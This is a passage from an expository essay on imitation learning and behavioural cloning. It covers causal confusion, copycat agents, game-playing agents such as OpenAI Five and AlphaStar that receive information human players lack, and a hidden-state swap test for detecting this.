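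In the row of squares, the same fault would help for a while. Teachers who step left always keep going left, so a clone that remembers its first random step would walk straight to one end instead of going back and forth. If the goal wasn't there, the clone would be in a situation that no teacher had been in.

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, found self-delusion in a small network trained on recordings of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. The correct settings of ten switches are the same in every game and the other five vary, but the experts always know the whole code. The network learned the ten fixed settings and had to guess the other five. Because the experts' locks always opened, it predicted that the lock would open after its own guesses too. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predictions and the truth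 was 1.39. The team then trained it further on its own games, with the failures labelled as failures. Its predictions became much more accurate, with the divergence falling to 0.18, but the rate at which it found the right code hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%.

The same thing might happen in language models. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a model that doesn't know who wrote a paper guesses "Maxwell", then treats the name in its own text as if an informed writer had put it there, so it keeps naming Maxwell as the author. They propose this explanation but did not test it on a large language model.

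A clone may also lack information about the person it is copying. Douglas and colleagues imagine a game in which players pick a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. If the recorded players choose at random, one in eight wins with diamonds and two in eight win after starting with a heart. Engineers often ask a trained model for the moves of a winner, and here the model will start with a heart two times out of three. If it did start with a diamond, it would also play diamonds in the next two rounds, because every recorded winner who started with a diamond did so. The model chooses its first move using the odds for the average recorded player, whereas a person would know what they planned to play next.

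Even a clone that predicts people perfectly has these faults, unlike the ordinary drift in which a clone's small errors carry it into unfamiliar situations. Ortega and colleagues propose to remove them by having an informed expert present during training. The agent acts, the expert reveals what they would have done, and the agent is scored on the probability it gave to the expert's action. The game then continues from what the agent did. This doesn't work with a fixed set of recordings, because once the agent's action differs from the recorded one, the recording no longer shows what would happen next. Another recording that begins with the agent's action may come from a game in which $z$ was different. How to remove the faults using recordings alone was an open problem when they wrote. The faults do little damage, though, when the agent's observations soon reveal what it was missing.

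### When imitation can succeed anyway

In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) worked out when an imitator can do without information that the person it copies had. They start with drone footage of cars on a highway. The footage shows positions and speeds but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver behind can see. In their simplified version, every quantity is 0 or 1, and the right choice of speed depends on both the traffic and the light. The driver always chooses correctly, but a clone trained on the footage is right half the time, because the light is on half the time whatever the traffic looks like.

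They call a demonstrator imitable if a policy learned from the recordings is sure to give the outcome $Y$, such as a safe drive, the same distribution as the demonstrator's actions gave it. To find out, draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and delete the arrows that leave the action $X$. The demonstrator is imitable if and only if the agent has some set of inputs $\mathbf{Z}$ that blocks every remaining connection between $X$ and $Y$:

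$$(Y \perp X \mid \mathbf{Z}) \ \text{ in the diagram without the arrows out of } X.$$

The agent should then clone the person using only the inputs in $\mathbf{Z}$. Zhang and colleagues call this the π-backdoor criterion. The tail light example fails it because the light affects both the driver's action and whether that action is safe, and the footage contains nothing to block the connection. If the driver reacted to a light that made no difference to the outcome, the clone could average over it and do as well as the driver.

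An extra input can therefore make a clone worse. In a second highway example, the clone can also see whether the car on the left is braking. That car's driver brakes because of the tail light in front or because of bad weather, which also affects the outcome. If the car on the left is braking and the light in front is off, the weather is probably bad. So in the recordings, drivers who don't slow down while the neighbour brakes are more likely to be in bad weather, although they aren't responding to it. The clone copies how often drivers slow down when the neighbour brakes, but it can't see the light, so its actions are no longer related to the weather in the same way. In a simulation, a clone that used only the speed of the car in front reproduced the distribution of outcomes almost exactly, with a distance of 0.002. For the clone that used both inputs, the distance was 0.29.

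Imitability concerns outcomes, so it is a weaker requirement than behavioural resemblance. Even when the criterion for imitability fails, the probabilities in the data sometimes let an imitator match the demonstrator's results. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the demonstrator switches between two actions and succeeds 82% of the time, and an imitator that always takes the first action succeeds just as often.

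These methods require someone to draw the diagram, and recordings alone seldom show what they leave out. Later methods handle more kinds of missing information. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate what only the expert can see from noise hidden from both expert and imitator, and use earlier events to correct for the noise. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, extend the π-backdoor approach to long tasks. In their tests, every method that ignored the causal structure failed to learn anything useful. But they built the test environments to contain hidden causes, so the results don't show how often such failures happen with ordinary recordings.

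### Agents that read the game's internal data

Game engines keep exact records of everything in the game, and giving an agent those records takes much less computation than having it interpret pictures. The best documented case is OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2 in 2019. It learned by playing against itself, so it is not an imitation agent, but *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists its inputs in full.

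Dota 2 is a game for two teams of five, and a "fog of war" hides any part of the map that is far from a team's own units and buildings. OpenAI Five received about 16,000 values seven and a half times a second. For each of up to 189 units, these included its position, the direction it faced, its speed, the damage it could do, and its health at each of the last 16 steps. Units in the fog were left out, except that the program kept receiving the last visible observation of an enemy hero who had gone into the fog. Some of the values aren't shown directly on the screen. For example, a script used visible events to estimate the time since a unit last attacked.

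Berner and colleagues took care to give the program only information a player could find out, and they left out a few small things that players can. But a player sees only one part of the map in detail at a time and has to click on units and open menus to get much of this information, while the program got all of it at every step. Berner and colleagues accept this as an imperfection but don't think it distorts the comparison with human players much. They were interested in strategy, and drawing the screen for every training game would have made training cost many times more. AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game StarCraft II, raises similar questions about its view of the map and the limits on its actions.

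In the more recent *Human-like Bots for Tactical Shooters Using Compute-Efficient Sensors*, Justesen, Kaselimi and colleagues (2025) trained imitation agents on 48.6 hours of play by 28 people in a two-against-two shooting game. The bots had to run on an ordinary computer's processor in a few milliseconds, so they receive no images. Instead, 225 rays extend from the character's forehead, most densely around the centre of the view, and give the distance and type of whatever they hit. The rays extend beyond a player's vertical field of view, so a bot can sense the ground near its feet. An additional ray goes to each important object within a 90-degree view, so that the bot doesn't miss a distant enemy located between the other rays. Eight directional sound sensors give the distance of footsteps, shots and other noises up to 100 metres away.

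These inputs approximate sight and hearing, though the distances are more exact than a player's. But the bots also receive facts that come from neither kind of sensor, including the distances to the nearest enemy and the nearest enemy grenade. Justesen and colleagues don't state that a bot must be able to see or hear the enemy to receive this distance. If there is no such requirement, a bot in a silent room knows how close the nearest enemy is on the other side of the wall.

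A clone may use this number to predict what players did, even though the players themselves didn't have it. The hidden distance would be useless for this if the clone's other inputs contained everything the players perceived. But the sensors are coarser than a screen, and the players may have called out to each other. The distance can then supply some of the information the clone is missing, such as what a player learned from a shout. So an agent that has less information than a player in one respect has a reason to use information the player lacked in another.

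In the fork example, suppose the teammate is right about the crate 95% of the time. A clone that gets no sound but reads the crate's position from the game's memory can match the players on 95% of turns by always going to the crate. With well-calibrated probabilities, its average log-likelihood is −0.20. The clone that has only the screen matches the players on 50% of turns and scores −0.69. The clone with the hidden information therefore does better on both measures of behavioural resemblance.

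Justesen and colleagues assessed their bots using statistics such as shots and kills per round, maps of where the bots spent their time, and the judgments of 20 experienced gamers, who were asked to label 32 fifteen-second clips. The gamers labelled clips of bots "human" in 30% of judgments and "bot" in 54%, and were unsure in the rest. They labelled clips of people "bot" in 25% of judgments. None of these measures could show whether the bots used the hidden distance.

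### Swapping the hidden state

Another kind of test can. Let $O$ be everything a person could perceive up to the present moment, including earlier sights and sounds, and let $H$ be the hidden state, the facts about the game that the person could not perceive. The person's action depends on $O$ and on things inside the person, such as skill, mood and chance. The hidden state has no way to reach the action except through $O$. Therefore, for all hidden states $h$ and $h'$,

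$$p_{\text{human}}(a \mid o, h) = p_{\text{human}}(a \mid o, h').$$

One test is to replace $h$ with $h'$ while keeping the screen and sound the same. If $\pi(a \mid o, h)$ differs from $\pi(a \mid o, h')$, the agent's actions depend on hidden information that no person playing fairly could have had.

At the fork, the researcher moves the crate to the right-hand branch while the teammate still says "left". Players go left, because nothing they can see or hear has changed. The clone that reads the crate's position goes right.

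The researcher saves the game at a chosen moment, changes one hidden fact, reloads it with the agent's memory unchanged, and checks that the picture and sound are identical. If the policy's probabilities are available, one pair of versions is enough, because any difference beyond rounding error shows that the agent responds to the hidden fact. If only the actions are visible, the researcher needs many replays, because a policy that acts at random varies between them anyway. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 55% in how often the agent takes some action, at the 5% significance level, the researcher needs about 1,600 replays of each version. The comparison has to stop as soon as the change becomes visible, for example when an enemy that was moved walks into the room.

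The swap also works in the other direction. If the agent's input stays fixed, something else the person can perceive changes, and the person's behaviour changes too, then the person was using information that the agent lacks. *RAIL* describes this situation, in which two states look identical to the student. In the padlock game, changing the last five settings changes the experts' moves, but the clone starts with the same guesses.

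A failed test is strong evidence that the agent uses information a player lacks, provided that the swap changed nothing a player could have noticed. Moving an enemy behind a wall may also move a shadow or change a faint sound, and the agent may be responding to that. Researchers don't seem to use the test much on game-playing agents, although it is easy to run for anyone who controls the game. Justesen and colleagues report no such swap, and Berner and colleagues argue instead from the design of OpenAI Five's inputs.

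Passing the test proves much less. Like any conflict case, the test covers only what someone thought to change, so it could miss a bot that uses an enemy's hidden distance only when the enemy is within ten metres. An agent that receives only the screen, like VPT's clone, passes automatically. So would OpenAI Five for a unit in the fog, if its inputs are as described. For a unit outside the fog but on a distant part of the map, the result depends on whether "could perceive" means what was on the player's screen at that moment or what the player could have clicked on. Most importantly, the test covers only information that is hidden from people. The clone that turns round for shadows and ignores footsteps would pass, because the player can see the shadow on the screen.

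## Agents that follow cues the person did not act on

A cue that the person saw and ignored can mislead a clone as badly as one the person never saw. The shadow in the shooting game was such a cue, and an engineer might remove it by adding sound. Other cues are harder to remove because the person's own actions cause them, so they accompany those actions in almost every recorded moment.

### The light on the dashboard

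*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two clones learn to drive from the same footage. Clone A sees the view through the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Clone B sees the same picture with the dashboard blacked out. Both predict the driver's recorded actions well, but only clone B drives well on the road, because clone A has learned to brake when the light is on.

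An invented example shows how clone A can score so highly. In an hour of footage at ten frames a second, the driver brakes 60 times for six seconds each. The light shows what the driver did one frame earlier, so the rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of each braking and the first frame after it. Those are 120 of the 36,000 frames, so the rule matches the driver 99.7% of the time. Learning to spot pedestrians as well could raise that by at most 0.3 percentage points, and finding a pedestrian in a picture is much harder than seeing whether a light is on.

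When clone A drives, the light is off at first, so the clone doesn't brake and the light stays off. If it draws its actions at random from well-calibrated probabilities, it will brake now and then. The driver started braking in 60 of the 32,400 frames with the light off and released the brake in 60 of the 3,600 frames with it on, so in each frame the clone starts braking with probability 1/540 or releases the brake with probability 1/60. On average it brakes 60 times an hour for six seconds at a time, like the driver, so a comparison of braking statistics would find no difference, even though the clone's braking has nothing to do with pedestrians.

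In the example's causal diagram, or causal graph, the state of the road and the driver's action at one moment have arrows to every part of the next state, including the pedestrian's position and the light. Only some parts of the state have arrows to the driver's next action, and the pedestrian's position is one of them but the light is not. The light and the braking still go together in the recordings because they have a common cause in the past. A pedestrian who stepped into the road a moment ago made the driver brake, which turned on the light, and the driver is still braking because the pedestrian is still there.

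Behavioural cloning learns $p(A \mid X)$, the probability of the driver's action $A$ when the state is observed to be $X$. The parts of the state that the driver acts on determine $p(A \mid \mathrm{do}(X))$, the probability of the action when someone sets the state from outside. If someone rewired the dashboard's brake indicator light and switched it on and off, the driver's braking wouldn't change. de Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a model that predicts the expert's action after every such intervention must correctly identify which parts of the state cause the action.

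As with the shadow clone, the average over held-out records hides the fault. Clone A would miss nearly all of the conflict cases, the frames in which braking begins, but there are only 60 of them in an hour. Letting the clone drive reveals the fault, because the clone's own actions then control the light, and the pedestrian no longer affects it by making the driver brake.

The light is clone A's reason for braking, in the sense that switching it on or off changes what the clone does. The driver brakes for a different reason, and the light comes on as a result.

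### Experiments with the previous action

To see whether real networks make this mistake, de Haan and colleagues added a similar cue to five standard test problems: MountainCar, in which a car has to rock its way out of a valley; Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They compared two clones that had the same network design and learned from the same demonstrations. One received the usual observation plus the previous action, shown as an extra number or, in the Atari games, as a small digit on the screen. The other received random noise in place of the extra number or, in the Atari games, the unaltered screen.

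Programs trained by reward, not people, gave the demonstrations. This matters less because the researchers added the cue to the clone's input themselves, so they know the expert wasn't acting on it.

Both clones learned to predict held-out expert actions with almost no error. The clone without the cue approached the expert's results as demonstrations increased. The clone with the cue needed many more demonstrations to match it, or never matched it. In Pong, the clone with the cue had the lower held-out error but played worse.

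De Haan and colleagues also reproduce a result from Wang and colleagues, who cloned driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V from overhead images. One clone also received the car's past positions.

| | Held-out perplexity (lower is better) | Distance (no unit given) | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

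The clone with history predicted the recorded driving better but drove worse by all three measures. The spread in collisions is wide, and the figures don't show directly that the clone was following its own past motion. But extra information about the car would be unlikely to make the driving worse unless the clone was misusing it somehow.

In MountainCar, statistics computed from the recordings did not pick out the true causes of the expert's actions. De Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input gives about the expert's action. The two true causes gave 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the previous action, which was not a cause, gave 0.654. A standard method of finding causes measures how much information each input still gives once the preceding state and action are known. Those values were 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027 bits, all close to zero, because in this game the preceding state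 and action completely determine the next state. The method would therefore find no causes of the expert's actions.

### Testing the candidate causes

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose is to experiment. If an observation has $n$ parts and each may or may not be a cause, there are $2^n$ possible graphs, far too many to train a policy for each. So they train one network to cover them all. They write a graph as a list $G$ of $n$ zeros and ones, draw a new list at random during training, and multiply the observation $X$ by it, which blanks out every part marked 0:

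$$\pi_G(X) = f_\phi([X \odot G,\; G]).$$

The network $f_\phi$ receives the masked observation and the list, and learns to predict the expert's action from the parts that remain. After training, it can act as if any chosen set of parts caused the expert's actions.

The researchers then tried two ways to find the right $G$. In the first, the agent plays whole episodes with different lists, and a linear model estimates how much each part contributes to the total reward, so the researchers don't need to try every combination. The second automatically searches for conflict cases. The researchers let the agent play, pick out the states in which policies with different lists disagree most, and ask the expert what to do there. They keep the list that best predicts the expert's answers.

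Both ways found the correct causes in MountainCar and Hopper. The agent needed only tens of episodes of play to come close to the clone that had never seen the extra cue. When it asked an expert instead, it needed far fewer answers than DAgger, a method in which an expert labels the states that a clone reaches. DAgger took hundreds of answers to reach similar results in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. In the Atari games, where another network first had to compress the picture into 30 or 50 features, playing helped a lot but asking didn't work. De Haan and colleagues checked the result in Pong by regenerating frames with new values for the features that the method had rejected. The ball and paddles stayed in place, and the digit changed.

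Selecting by reward is the better method for an engineer, but it finds cues that make the agent play well, which may not be the ones the person used. If shadows revealed every approaching enemy, the clone that follows shadows would earn as much reward as the clone that follows sound. Asking the expert at least compares the candidates with the expert's own choices.

### Copycat agents

The previous action predicts the next one so well that a clone may do little more than repeat it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car at a red light. The driver brakes in every frame until the light turns green and then accelerates in every frame. A clone that repeats the last action matches the driver in every frame except one, but on the road it would wait at the light forever. It can infer the last action without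 being given it, because two successive frames show whether the car is moving.

Wen and colleagues expect the problem when an expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the history reveals past actions. They cloned programs that controlled six simulated bodies, giving the clones the joint positions from the last two frames but no speeds. They trained a small network to predict each expert's and each clone's next action from its previous nine actions. The clones were much easier to predict than the experts, with an error about three times smaller for a running cheetah and 38 times smaller for a humanoid. Clones that were more predictable relative to their experts also tended to earn less reward. One walker fell because its right knee kept repeating the same movement, and some cheetahs never started to run.

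Earlier studies often found that clones did best with a single frame. Here, clones with two frames did better than clones with one in five of the six tasks, since one frame can't show speed. A history can therefore contain information the agent needs as well as a shortcut, so discarding it doesn't always help.

The remedy from Wen and colleagues keeps the history but removes part of what it reveals. One part of the policy, the encoder, turns the frames into a set of features $e_t$, from which another part predicts the action $a_t$. During training, an opposing network tries to recover the previous action $a_{t-1}$ from $e_t$, and the encoder learns to prevent it. If the encoder hid everything about the previous action, it would also hide much of what it needs to predict the next one, because the two are usually alike. Wen and colleagues therefore give $a_t$ to the opposing network as well,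 so that the encoder tries to increase

$$H(a_{t-1} \mid e_t, a_t),$$

which is the uncertainty about the previous action that remains for someone who already knows the next one. A further penalty discourages the features from carrying any unnecessary information.

This raised the average reward in Hopper from 293 to 1,086, compared with the expert's 1,780. The walker's reward rose from 592 to 1,296, compared with the expert's 2,428, but the humanoid gained little. With the opposing network alone, the Hopper clone's error on held-out actions was more than ten times that of the ordinary clone (0.0095 against 0.0009), yet it earned more than twice the reward, so anyone choosing between the two by held-out error would have picked the worse one. The method did not yet improve results significantly with images as input.

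A person's previous action is sometimes a real reason for their next one. A driver who has begun to overtake usually finishes because they have begun, and people in psychology experiments may stick with an earlier choice out of habit. Centaur receives a participant's earlier choices along with each new question, so it could be following a shortcut or modelling the participant's habit.

Another way to break the pattern is to let the agent act during training, so that it experiences the consequences of its mistakes. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the agent acts in a simulator while a classifier is trained to distinguish its behaviour from the expert's, and the agent earns reward when the classifier mistakes its behaviour for the expert's. De Haan and colleagues found that adding the previous action made no significant difference to GAIL's learning, though GAIL needed about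 1,500 episodes in Hopper. But Qi, Abbeel and Grover (2022), in *Imitating, Fast and Slow*, found that the same kind of cue lowered GAIL's average score from 3,506 to 579 in Hopper and from 3,847 to 2,052 for a walker. They tested their agents under conditions that differed from training, whereas de Haan and colleagues compared scores during training, which may explain the difference. If so, acting in the simulator protects an agent only as long as the cue keeps behaving as it did there. Qi and colleagues recovered part of the loss by having the agent simulate several possible actions before each move and take the one that a learned reward rated highest.

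### Telling a robot what matters

Robots that learn from demonstrations can come to rely on objects that are irrelevant to the task. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, simulated a robot that picks up a red cube with one arm and passes it to the other. A script supplied the demonstrations, and six other cubes always lay in the same places on the table. An agent trained on these demonstrations with a common method, the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), completed the transfer in 89% of trials. When the researchers removed the six cubes, it succeeded in 23%.

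Their alternative, Causal-ACT, applies the masks of de Haan and colleagues to the robot's image features and selects a mask by reward. Its success rate fell only from 96% to 82%. With 153,600 image features, the search can try only a tiny share of the possible masks, but the selected mask still did better than a random one, which reached 48%. Ordinary ACT reached 91% when its training scenes contained varying numbers of extra cubes and scenes with few cubes were common enough. It reached only 34% when every varied scene still had all six.

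Chen and colleagues describe the failure as causal confusion, but it is a less clear case than the dashboard light, because cubes that never move can't by themselves predict the next action. The clone may have located the red cube by its position relative to the others, which would be a kind of false reason, or the empty table may just have looked unfamiliar.

In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), the teacher indicates the reasons for an action as well as demonstrating it. If a person shows a robot how to pick up a coffee cup that always stands beside a bowl, the robot may learn to reach for the place next to the bowl. To prevent this, the teacher sticks small printed markers on the things that matter and names them aloud, as in "pick up the cup". Software finds these objects in the camera image and blacks out the rest. The robot learns its actions from the masked images,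 while part of its internal representation has to reproduce the positions of the markers. Another network then learns to compute the same representation from complete images, so the robot can work without markers or instructions.

In one simulated test, the robot had to pick up a red block that had been on the left or right of the table in every demonstration. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always succeeded with the block in the middle, while each of the five rival methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. Some of that advantage may come from extra data, because CIVIL also trained on images of randomly arranged scenes, labelled with the block's position but not actions, that probably included blocks in the middle.

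*GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people looked to steer a clone's attention. Gaze data doesn't depend on what teachers can put into words, which helps because, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge, people use some visual cues without being aware of them. But people also look at things that don't affect what they do.

### Whether more data removes the problem

Dai and colleagues argue that no number of demonstrations helps if the misleading correlation is present in all of them. Let each row of a matrix $Z$ list the robot's inputs at one moment, and suppose that the person's actions are $ZW^*$ for some weights $W^*$. If the bowl always stands the same distance from the cup, there are other weights $V$, not all zero, for which $ZV = 0$. Then

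$$Z(W^* + V) = ZW^*,$$

so a robot with the weights $W^* + V$ matches every demonstration and reaches for the wrong place once the bowl has moved. Further demonstrations with the bowl in its usual position only add rows for which this is still true.

Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, studied robots that need a memory, for example to search drawers without opening the same one twice. On four real tasks, policies that received only the current images succeeded in 14.4% of trials on average. Policies that also received past images did no better, at 12.8%. In a task of moving handfuls of marshmallows to a bowl, a robot with a history of images sometimes made the dropping movement when its gripper was empty, as though replaying a demonstration. But when the team added more demonstrations for a mug-swapping task, the policy with the history got worse at first and then caught up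 with their best method. A 2026 paper by Yue and colleagues, cited in *Game2Player* (2026), makes a similar claim about game-playing agents in its title, *Scaling behavior cloning improves causal reasoning*.

The two positions are compatible because they concern different data. In the dashboard example, ten hours of footage contain 600 moments when the driver starts to brake with the light still off, instead of 60. The light rule is as accurate as before, but the network has ten times as many examples to learn about pedestrians from. More data helps when the false cue and the true one sometimes predict different actions, so a varied collection should help more than a long one. Even a great deal of video doesn't guarantee success, since the reward-trained VPT agent could still mistake a villager for a tree.

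Sobol Mark and colleagues think the main difficulty for robots with a memory is coverage. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and skilled demonstrators produce only a narrow selection, with few mistakes and recoveries. In one experiment, a simulated robot had to enter a seven-digit code, which required it to track how many buttons it had pressed. The team trained part of the network to report this number, which improved its accuracy on new recordings of the expert. During the robot's own attempts, however, accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the rate of successful entries fell from 56% to 19%. Although the count was the right concept to learn, training on it made the network rely more on features that indicated the count only in the expert's recordings.

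Training a policy to predict its next 50 actions instead of 10 helped. A likely reason is that the last action is a good guess for the next one but a much worse guess for the action 50 steps ahead.

The method that worked best in the tests gives the robot the current images and images of a few important past moments, such as each time it opened a drawer and could see inside. A vision-language model, a program that answers questions about pictures, picks out these moments. The policy then gets nearly the same input whether the robot has failed three grasps or none. The average success rate on the four real tasks rose to 53.6%. But someone first has to tell the vision-language model which events matter for each task, so the robot gets this part of the person's reasons from an instruction, not from the demonstrations.

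## Agents that see and react unlike a person

An agent can receive exactly what the player's screen showed and follow the same cues, yet take them in very differently. People see fine detail only in the small area their eyes point at. Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2019), in *Atari-HEAD*, recorded eye movements during Atari games on a screen that took up 44.6 by 28.5 degrees of the player's view. The area of sharp vision is about two degrees across and covers roughly a quarter of one per cent of that screen, so players keep moving their eyes and remember or guess the rest. They also react late and sometimes miss what they aim at. A network such as VPT's receives every pixel of every frame and sends its actions directly to the game, with no hand movement in between.

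In one recording of Freeway, a game about getting a chicken across a road, the player was watching a red car, and 205 milliseconds later a pink car hit the chicken. That was too little time for the player to look at the pink car and respond. A clone trained on this recording would see both cars equally clearly, but the action paired with that input would come from someone who hadn't noticed the pink car.

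### Reaction times in the recordings

A player takes about 250 to 300 milliseconds to see something and respond. Zhang and colleagues show how this delay affects demonstration data with an example from Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to catch a ball. The ball heads left, and the player presses "left" 287 milliseconds later. At 60 frames a second, that is 17 frames too late and the ball is gone, so the recording pairs the key press with a frame in which it makes no sense.

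A clone that sees only the current frame learns to press "left" when the ball is already lost. A clone with a memory can learn that the key press depends on the frame 17 steps back, and it will then react at human speed. It has the information at once, since nothing in the network takes 287 milliseconds, but it has learned to act later because the people in the recordings did. If engineers then train it with reward, reacting late loses it points, so training will tend to remove the delay.

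Engineers can also build the delay into the agent by withholding the last $d$ frames:

$$\pi(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_{t-d}).$$

A built-in reaction delay prevents recent frames from affecting an agent's action. The hidden-state swap can test whether an agent reacts with a human-like delay, since anything that appeared in the last fifth of a second is effectively hidden from a human player. The researcher puts an enemy on the screen and reads the policy's probabilities in the next frame. A person's behaviour cannot have changed yet, and neither can that of an agent with a built-in delay of more than one frame. An agent that has learned its delay only roughly may respond immediately.

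A fixed delay only roughly matches human timing. In a simple situation in Frostbite, one player took 217 milliseconds and a single glance to decide, but in a complicated one the same player took 1,158 milliseconds and several eye movements. People can also act early when they see where a ball is going.

Zhang and colleagues removed the mismatch by letting people play under the machine's conditions. Their version of each game waited at every frame until the player pressed a key, and ran at a comfortable 20 frames a second if the player held one down. Four amateurs played 20 games for 117 hours in total and made about 7.9 million recorded actions. In Breakout, they averaged 440 points in fifteen minutes, while people in an earlier study had averaged 32 at full speed. In eight games, their best scores were comparable to or better than the world record. The versions of the games may differ slightly,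 but an improvement this large suggests that ordinary players often fail because they lack time, and would know what to do if they had more.

### AlphaStar against the professionals

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and fight, all at once and in real time. As in Dota 2, a fog of war hides enemy units that are far from the player's own. Players see one part of the map in detail through a movable camera and the whole map in a small overview. Professionals issue hundreds of commands a minute.

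DeepMind's AlphaStar began as an imitation agent. For the final version, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained a policy on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, and then on 16,000 games won by much stronger players (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2019). This clone played on the game's official server and reached an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of ranked players. The team then had it play against a large and growing pool of other agents, rewarding it for winning and penalising it for departing from the clone's action probabilities. After 44 days, it was rated 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 with the game's three races (the sides a player can choose), above 99.8% of players. As with VPT, only the clone is strictly an imitation agent.

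In December 2018, an earlier version of AlphaStar beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, by five games to nil each, although TLO was not playing his usual race. DeepMind's announcement of the matches, *AlphaStar* (2019), reported that the agent averaged 277 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took 350 milliseconds on average to respond to what it observed. The agent received a list of every unit on the map that was not hidden, with each unit's attributes, so it didn't need a camera. DeepMind pointed out that it still switched between parts of the map about 30 times a minute, much like the professionals. But it had learned from people who had to look from place to place, so this pattern in its commands is weak evidence that its attention was similarly limited.

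The average action rates were disputed, and five days later DeepMind added a note saying that TLO's average was high because of rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, used the recordings to check what each side was doing during its bursts. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar was slower both on average (180 actions a minute against 270) and in its fastest five seconds (495 against 615). But MaNa was fastest early in the game, when he was switching between two groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar was fastest in battle, when it was moving and targeting individual units with perfect accuracy.

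Korzekwa then looked at fifteen other games between professionals. During fights, the players usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute over five seconds, and he could not confidently find anyone above about 450 after excluding needless clicks and orders to the base. AlphaStar had averaged over 400 for five seconds in combat fourteen times. He concluded that its speed had probably affected the result substantially. His limits for human players are approximate because he judged by eye which actions belonged to a fight and is not an expert at the game, but comparing speeds during fights is more relevant than comparing match averages.

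DeepMind argued that better decisions had won the matches. Its main evidence was that a new version with a camera became almost as strong as the original in the company's internal ratings. Those ratings came from games between agents, so they give some evidence about the effect of the camera but very little about whether speed matters against people. MaNa beat a prototype with a camera in a later exhibition match, but the prototype had trained for only seven days.

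Professional StarCraft players click more than they need to, and an agent trained to imitate them learns this too. Boing Boing reported a theory by a critic called Pietikäinen that AlphaStar had picked up this useless clicking and couldn't unlearn it, so DeepMind had to allow it a higher rate of actions, which it then used in battle. If he was right, imitating people helped make AlphaStar faster than any person. He thought the theory was likely but had no direct evidence for it.

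### A camera, a delay and a speed limit

For the final version, DeepMind limited what the agent could see and do, and consulted professional players, including TLO, who became a co-author of the paper.

The first was a camera that the agent had to move, which used up one of its actions. Enemy units outside the camera appeared only with their owner, their position and whether they were currently in sight. This made the game harder. In a test against the strongest ordinary computer opponent built into the game, clones with the camera won 87% of the time and clones without it won 96%. TLO noticed that the final agent no longer caught everything when he attacked in several places.

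Inside the camera's view, though, the agent saw differently from a person. Everything in view was equally clear to it. It still received a list, with room for 512 units and other objects, that gave the exact health of each and the time until its next attack. As Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge, players have to infer or remember some of this, and the list also included units hidden behind others on the screen.

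The delays had two sources. About 110 milliseconds passed between the agent observing a frame and its action taking effect. The agent also decided in advance how long to wait before observing again, on average 370 milliseconds and sometimes for seconds. It learned these pauses from the recorded games, since the waiting time was part of each action it learned to predict. If every pause lasted exactly 370 milliseconds and events happened at random times, the agent would react after 295 milliseconds on average, which is about right for a person. But individual reactions would range from 110 to 480 milliseconds, and 38% would take less than 250. The agent would sometimes react much faster than a person because an event happened just before its next observation.

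The limit on speed was 22 actions in any five seconds. DeepMind counts choosing some units, an ability and a target as one action, while the game may count it as three, so the cap works out at up to 792 actions a minute on the game's counter. The game also counts "effective" actions, a measure meant to leave out needless repeats. Vinyals and colleagues report these for the final agent and its human opponents:

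| Race | AlphaStar: mean | Top 0.1% of moments | Maximum | Players: mean | Top 0.1% of moments | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 183 | 487 | 571 | 174 | 671 | 873 |
| Protoss | 187 | 503 | 587 | 165 | 739 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | 211 | 655 | 823 | 205 | 1,259 | 4,166 |

The agent was slightly faster than its opponents on average and had lower peaks. But Korzekwa's objection to match averages also applies to these peaks. A Zerg player can hold down one key to turn a whole row of larvae into soldiers, and each one counts as an action, but the table doesn't separate such moments from fights. In the ladder games Korzekwa checked informally, the agent's bursts reached only about 380 actions a minute and happened outside combat, which suggests that the cap had removed most of the earlier advantage.

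A cap on the number of actions also treats all actions as equally difficult, and for a hand they aren't. According to Fitts's law, a standard result on aimed movement, the time to reach a target of width $W$ at distance $D$ is about

$$T = a + b \log_2\!\left(\frac{D}{W} + 1\right),$$

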